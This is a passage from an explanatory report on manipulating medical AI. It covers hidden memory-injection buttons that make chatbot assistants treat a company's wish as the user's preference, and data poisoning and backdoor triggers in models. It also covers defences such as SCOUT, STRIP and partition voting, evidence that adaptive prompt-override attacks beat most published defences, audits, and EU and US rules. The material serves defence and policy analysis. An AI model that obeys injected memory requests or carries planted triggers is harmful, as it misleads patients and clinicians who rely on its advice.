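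The same text can also reach a chatbot by more than one route. A page that a chatbot finds by search today may enter the training data of next year's model. *Cureus* has marked its article as retracted, but copies that developers downloaded in 2025 contain the sentence about bixonimania without that mark. An assistant might also save a claim from a web page to its memory for a user, where the claim would remain after the page was removed. Correcting only the live page may therefore stop most of the false answers now, but some may return later.

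### Where marketing becomes deception

Companies have long tried to rank high in search results, and they use many of the same methods to appear in chatbot answers. A clinic helps patients when it publishes its true success rates in clear language so that a chatbot can find and quote them. A labeled advertisement beside an answer is also ordinary marketing, even if it persuades someone to choose a more expensive treatment.

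Sellers of the memory tools present them as part of this tradition, advertising a "growth hack" that helps websites "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft disagrees, mainly because users haven't knowingly agreed to the practice, and compares it with adware, software that puts unwanted advertisements on someone's computer. Even so, two of its researchers discussed on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast how legitimate marketing can blur into a security risk.

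Microsoft has the better argument. A reader who clicks "Summarize" has agreed to a summary, and nothing on the button mentions future recommendations. The hidden request is deceptive even if the clinic's advice is excellent, because it makes the assistant treat the company's wish as the patient's own preference. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, since a false statement about a drug is deceptive even if the company publishes it openly.

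Some cases are harder to judge. A clinic might publish a comparison of ten hospitals and rank itself first. If the clinic's name is at the top of the page, a human reader can allow for its bias, but a chatbot may repeat the ranking and leave out who wrote it, which is the information that made the page fair. The clinic hasn't lied, so the chatbot's developer is mostly responsible, unless the clinic wrote the page hoping that chatbots would repeat the ranking without naming it as the source.

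The clinic could make the memory button honest by labeling it "Summarize this page and remember us as a trusted source". Patients could then decide whether to click it, though fewer probably would.

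## Detecting and deterring manipulation

An honest label on a memory button depends on the clinic's willingness to provide one. Hospitals, insurers and developers also need protection from people who deliberately supply false data. All the technical defences have gaps, so protection also relies heavily on audits and the law.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance records show who created each training example, when, and who has changed it since. Suppose 50 hospitals contribute a million scans to a model's training data, and a reviewer finds a false label on one scan. If the records show which technician entered the label, the developer can check that technician's other 2,000 scans instead of searching the whole million.

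The publisher of a dataset drawn from the web can list a hash of each file next to its address. If someone buys an expired domain and puts different files there, the hashes no longer match and the developer's software can reject the files. The software will also reject files with harmless changes, because compressing an image or correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash too.

For hospitals, the main burden of tracking provenance is staff time, since their systems log changes in different ways. The records can't reveal data that was false from the start. At Göttingen, even a perfect log would have shown only that hospital staff reported the false dialysis data through the usual channel.

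Developers also filter text before training on it, using rules and small models that discard spam, duplicates and badly written pages. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the filters rejected over 90% of the planted comments that reached them. But these filters mostly score pages on how they are written, so a well-written false article may pass more easily than a badly written true one. Stricter filters also discard useful text, such as rambling forum posts by patients with a rare disease. Checking the facts, as Alber's team did with a graph of medical relations, catches false claims but also rejects many true ones.

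### Searching for suspicious training examples

A trigger has to change the model's answer, and a developer can measure that influence. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) uses this influence to find poisoned examples before the final training run. It first trains a small temporary model on part of the suspect data, then deletes one word at a time from each example and records how far the model's score for a particular answer falls.

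In the invented clinic's poisoned model, deleting the odd phrase lowers z from 2 to −2 for an applicant who scores 40, so the phrase has an influence of 4. Deleting an ordinary word might change z by 0.1. SCOUT averages each word's influence over the examples with the suspect answer and flags the words with the highest averages. It then deletes every example that has both a flagged word and that answer, and the developer trains the final model on the rest.

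The table shows how often the trigger still produced the attacker's answer with SCOUT and with ONION, an older method that looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. The first two rows come from a small text classifier and the third from a chatbot with 1 billion parameters.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in news articles | 100% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary medical vocabulary in descriptions of symptoms | 94.2% | 72.6% | 31.4% |
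| Ordinary medical vocabulary in questions to a chatbot | 90.3% | 81.7% | 52.3% |

ONION did well against the rare-word trigger but failed when the attacker chose vocabulary that belongs in medical text. SCOUT scores one word at a time, so it is less effective when the trigger is a writing style, and 42% to 67% of those attacks still worked. Afane and colleagues leave it to future research to test SCOUT against attackers who design their poison to evade it.

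The search adds a modest 19% to 32% to training time, but the loss of genuine records may matter more. SCOUT flags a fixed percentage of words, starting with the most influential, even if nobody has poisoned the data. In medical text, the most influential words are often real symptoms, so the developer would delete the records of genuine patients who had both the symptom and the suspect diagnosis.

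The experiments also poisoned 5% to 10% of the training examples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 out of 100,000 to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. If the trigger is a common word, averaging could hide the influence of so few poisoned examples.

Defences against malicious prompts have done badly when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts that override a language model's instructions or safety training. They tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The experiment didn't cover training data, but it gives good reason to distrust any defence tested only against older attacks.

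### Testing a finished model

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts poisoning defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act after training need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of clean examples. A hospital that uses a model through a vendor's website usually lacks that access, so it depends on the vendor to run these defences.

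One such test looks for the smallest change that pushes many inputs towards the same answer. In the clinic's poisoned model, an applicant who scores 30 needs 30 more points to reach a 50% probability of approval, but adding the odd phrase is enough for anyone who scores above 20. A shortcut that works for so many applicants suggests a backdoor. The search is much harder in a language model, where the trigger could be any of trillions of phrases.

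Another method, STRIP, checks each input as it arrives by altering it in several ways and recording whether the answer changes. An ordinary input gets varying answers when much of its text changes, while one with a trigger may keep getting the same answer. Each check requires several extra runs of the model. STRIP could also mistakenly flag some genuine cases that give steady answers, such as a patient with every sign of a heart attack. In tests by Afane and colleagues, a backdoor in three models that diagnosed patients from their symptoms still worked 27% to 77% of the time with STRIP in place.

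Neither test is designed to find a false belief that needs no trigger, such as the vaccine misinformation in Alber's models.

### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works without finding the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into, say, 101 parts and trains a separate model on each. All 101 models then vote on each new case, and the system uses the most common answer.

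A hash of each example alone determines which part it goes into. Adding a false example therefore doesn't move the others, and only one of the 101 models learns from it. At worst, the false example changes that model's vote.

Suppose 70 models vote to approve an applicant and 31 vote to refuse. Each changed vote takes one from approval and adds one to refusal, so the gap of 39 shrinks by 2. After 19 false examples, the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the applicant is still approved. A twentieth could make it 50 to 51. The guarantee holds whatever the false examples contain, and it applies equally to removed examples.

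Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may go into a different part. Nine altered records therefore cannot overturn a vote of 70 to 31.

| Vote | Added or removed examples tolerated | Altered examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 70 to 31 | 19 | 9 |
| 52 to 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 to 50 | 0 | 0 |

The method gives almost no protection when the vote is close, and a cheat would be most likely to choose these borderline cases. The guarantee also covers wrong answers, so if 70 models trained on clean data would approve an unfit applicant, the method protects that mistake.

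*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data.

Partition voting reduces accuracy because each model learns from only about 1% of the data. If a hospital had 10,000 scans, 300 of which showed a rare cancer, each model would train on about 99 scans, and only about three of those would show the cancer. Splitting the data into fewer parts gives each model more data, but an attacker then needs to change fewer votes.

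The guarantee is also much weaker on hard tasks. For images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 added or removed training images. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee at least half against nine such changes to a training set of 50,000 images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly proportional to the training set's size divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided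 its models learn from as few examples as possible.

For a task that takes 200 examples to learn, a training set of 20,000 would tolerate roughly 100 poisoned examples, and a set of 200,000 roughly 1,000. Collecting more clean data would therefore help, whereas it made almost no difference in Souly's experiments with ordinary training.

Partition voting is impractical for large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, all of which would have to agree without the poison. The poison could then change the vote from 501 to 0 to as close as 251 to 250. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used for Souly's largest model among 501 models would leave about 520 million each, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in those experiments. All 501 models would have to answer every question, and votes on free text are hard to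 count because two models can give the same advice in different words. The method is better suited to small classifiers, such as one that sorts insurance claims.

### Limits on queries and on detail

An operator can make probing harder by limiting how many queries each person can send. But a few applicants who pool their answers can still find the clinic's threshold, because the search takes only seven queries.

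Tramèr's team found that reducing the detail in each answer does more to hinder probing, but honest users also lose that detail. If a classifier is 51% confident that one mole is malignant and 99% confident about another, but reports only "malignant" for both, the doctor can't tell which result needs a second look. An insurer that refuses a claim without giving a reason makes probing harder, but also makes it harder for a doctor to correct a mistake or appeal.

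Neither limit stops an attack that someone develops on a similar model, as Finlayson's team did.

### Audits and penalties

An auditor compares what someone reported with a source that is harder to fake, such as a laboratory result or a dialysis bill. Audits can also deter people whose records nobody checks, if the expected loss from misreporting is large enough.

Suppose a false claim brings a provider $1,000. The insurer checks 5% of claims at random and recognises every false claim it checks. The provider gains $1,000 in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the provider gets nothing for the claim and loses an amount L through penalties, legal costs and damage to its reputation. The average gain is:

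0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × L

This is zero when L is $19,000, so a provider who cares only about money will cheat unless the loss when caught is more than that. The table shows how the required loss depends on the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 |
| 2.5% | $39,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 |

A false claim's chance of detection is lower than the share of claims checked if auditors miss some of the false claims they check. If auditors check 5% of claims but miss half of the false ones because an AI scribe has written convincing notes, the chance is 2.5%.

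Repeated cheating is easier to deter. If a provider submits 100 false claims, there is a 99.4% chance that the insurer will check at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If the insurer then reviews all the provider's claims and recovers the full $100,000, even a small additional penalty makes the scheme unprofitable. The False Claims Act can add triple damages and a penalty for every claim, but only if a case is brought under the Act and succeeds.

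Auditors find more false reports per hour if they target suspicious cases, as the German liver inspectors did. But hospitals can learn what makes a case look suspicious and avoid it. If auditors also check some cases at random, every false report has some chance of being audited.

Most of the work of an audit falls on honest providers. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are false. A 5% audit will check about 10 false claims and 490 honest ones. If finding the records for each claim takes an hour, honest providers will spend about 490 hours on the audit. If auditors also misjudge 1% of the honest claims, about five providers will wrongly face the $19,000 loss.

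Rare checks with high penalties save the insurer money but make each of these mistakes worse. Honest doctors may protect themselves by leaving out diagnoses that are hard to prove, which makes the records less accurate. More frequent checks with smaller penalties would be fairer, especially with a quick appeal, but at a 20% rate the insurer would have to check 2,000 claims instead of 500.

### Privacy and the inspection of training records

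Privacy rules make training data harder to audit than insurance claims. Hospitals usually remove names, exact dates and record numbers before they share data with a developer, so an auditor who finds a suspicious scan can't check the diagnosis against the patient's chart. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, so the developer receives only changes to the model and has no records to inspect. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy laws can unintentionally shield attackers by restricting the analysis needed to detect them.

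A hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping a private key that links each shared record to the original chart. An auditor bound by the same confidentiality rules as the staff could check a random sample inside the hospital and tell the developer only how many records failed. This method requires an auditor at every hospital, and an insider who controls the key could still hide false records.

Reconciling audits with deletion is harder. A recording of a visit would let an auditor check an AI scribe's notes, but it may contain things the patient wants nobody else to hear. Keeping recordings for a few months would allow random audits of recent visits, but investigators who became suspicious a year later would no longer have the recordings.

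### Separating sponsors from rules

Even perfect training records and security tests would not have stopped Purdue's pain alert, because it worked as its designers intended. Preventing that kind of influence requires keeping the people who pay for a system out of decisions about what it recommends. A sponsor could contribute to a fund, while clinicians with no financial ties to the sponsor choose what triggers an alert, which treatments it lists and which results count as success. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors provides some of this separation by requiring independent review of sponsored alerts.

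Sponsors will probably pay less if they get no influence, and practices that relied on free software would have to buy it. Independent reviewers can also be hard to find, because the specialists who know most about a drug have often worked for its maker.

A sponsor can still influence the software by choosing what to fund. A pain alert might follow the guideline but exist only because an opioid maker paid for it, while nobody paid for an alert about kidney disease. Sponsors may also fund the research behind the guideline.

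### The EU and FDA rules

The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers and regulators common terms for data poisoning, backdoors and other attacks, and describes known defences and their limits. Following it is voluntary.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices, emergency triage software, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

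Article 15 isn't aimed at a sponsor whom the developer invites to help write the rules, or at a surgeon who enters false data with a valid login, because neither is an unauthorised third party in the ordinary sense. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't intend for medical decisions will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, a group that included medical devices in the original Act.

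The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the agency a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components, but the list doesn't have to cover training data. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should address, but FDA guidance is not binding.

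Much decision support software isn't legally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that gives recommendations to clinicians if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and lets them independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA eased its guidance on this exemption. It now generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software is otherwise exempt. Purdue's alert would probably have been exempt, since it only showed doctors a menu of treatments. Hospital billing software is also outside the FDA's device rules.

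### US disclosure rules for decision support

The US has also required disclosure of who paid for decision support. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from the health department's office for health information technology (ONC), sets out what medical record software must do to gain federal certification. For alerts based on a guideline, the software must let designated users see the source, the developer, the revision date and who funded the technical work. For predictive models, it must also show known risks and the criteria for including or excluding training records. The vendor must analyse risks to the model's security and have policies for acquiring and managing data.

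ONC applies these requirements to any tool that a vendor supplies as part of a certified product, even if another company developed it. The requirements don't cover a chatbot that a doctor opens separately, or an insurer's own claims software.

Most of these requirements are about to end. On October 28, 2026, ONC published a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), to reduce the burden on software developers. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the rule removes the disclosure and risk-management requirements for decision support and takes effect on December 28.

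The office cites developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith. The opioid alert offers some support for this view. When Purdue's alert went live in 2016, certification rules already required software to let users see who had funded an alert, yet the alert ran for almost three years.

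Low readership is still a weak reason to stop disclosing the funding source. The disclosure takes one line, and a single pharmacist or journalist who reads it can warn others. The case for keeping the longer forms for predictive models is less clear, because they take more work to complete and a vendor can't disclose poisoned data it doesn't know about.

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. The office has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. It also kept the security requirements for certified software, including the tamper-resistant logs that the proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have dropped. Investigators need those logs to find out who changed a record.

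Many of the removed protections will now depend on contracts between vendors and their customers, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A large hospital group can refuse to buy software unless the vendor names the sponsors of its alerts and lets an auditor inspect the training records, but a three-doctor practice will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.
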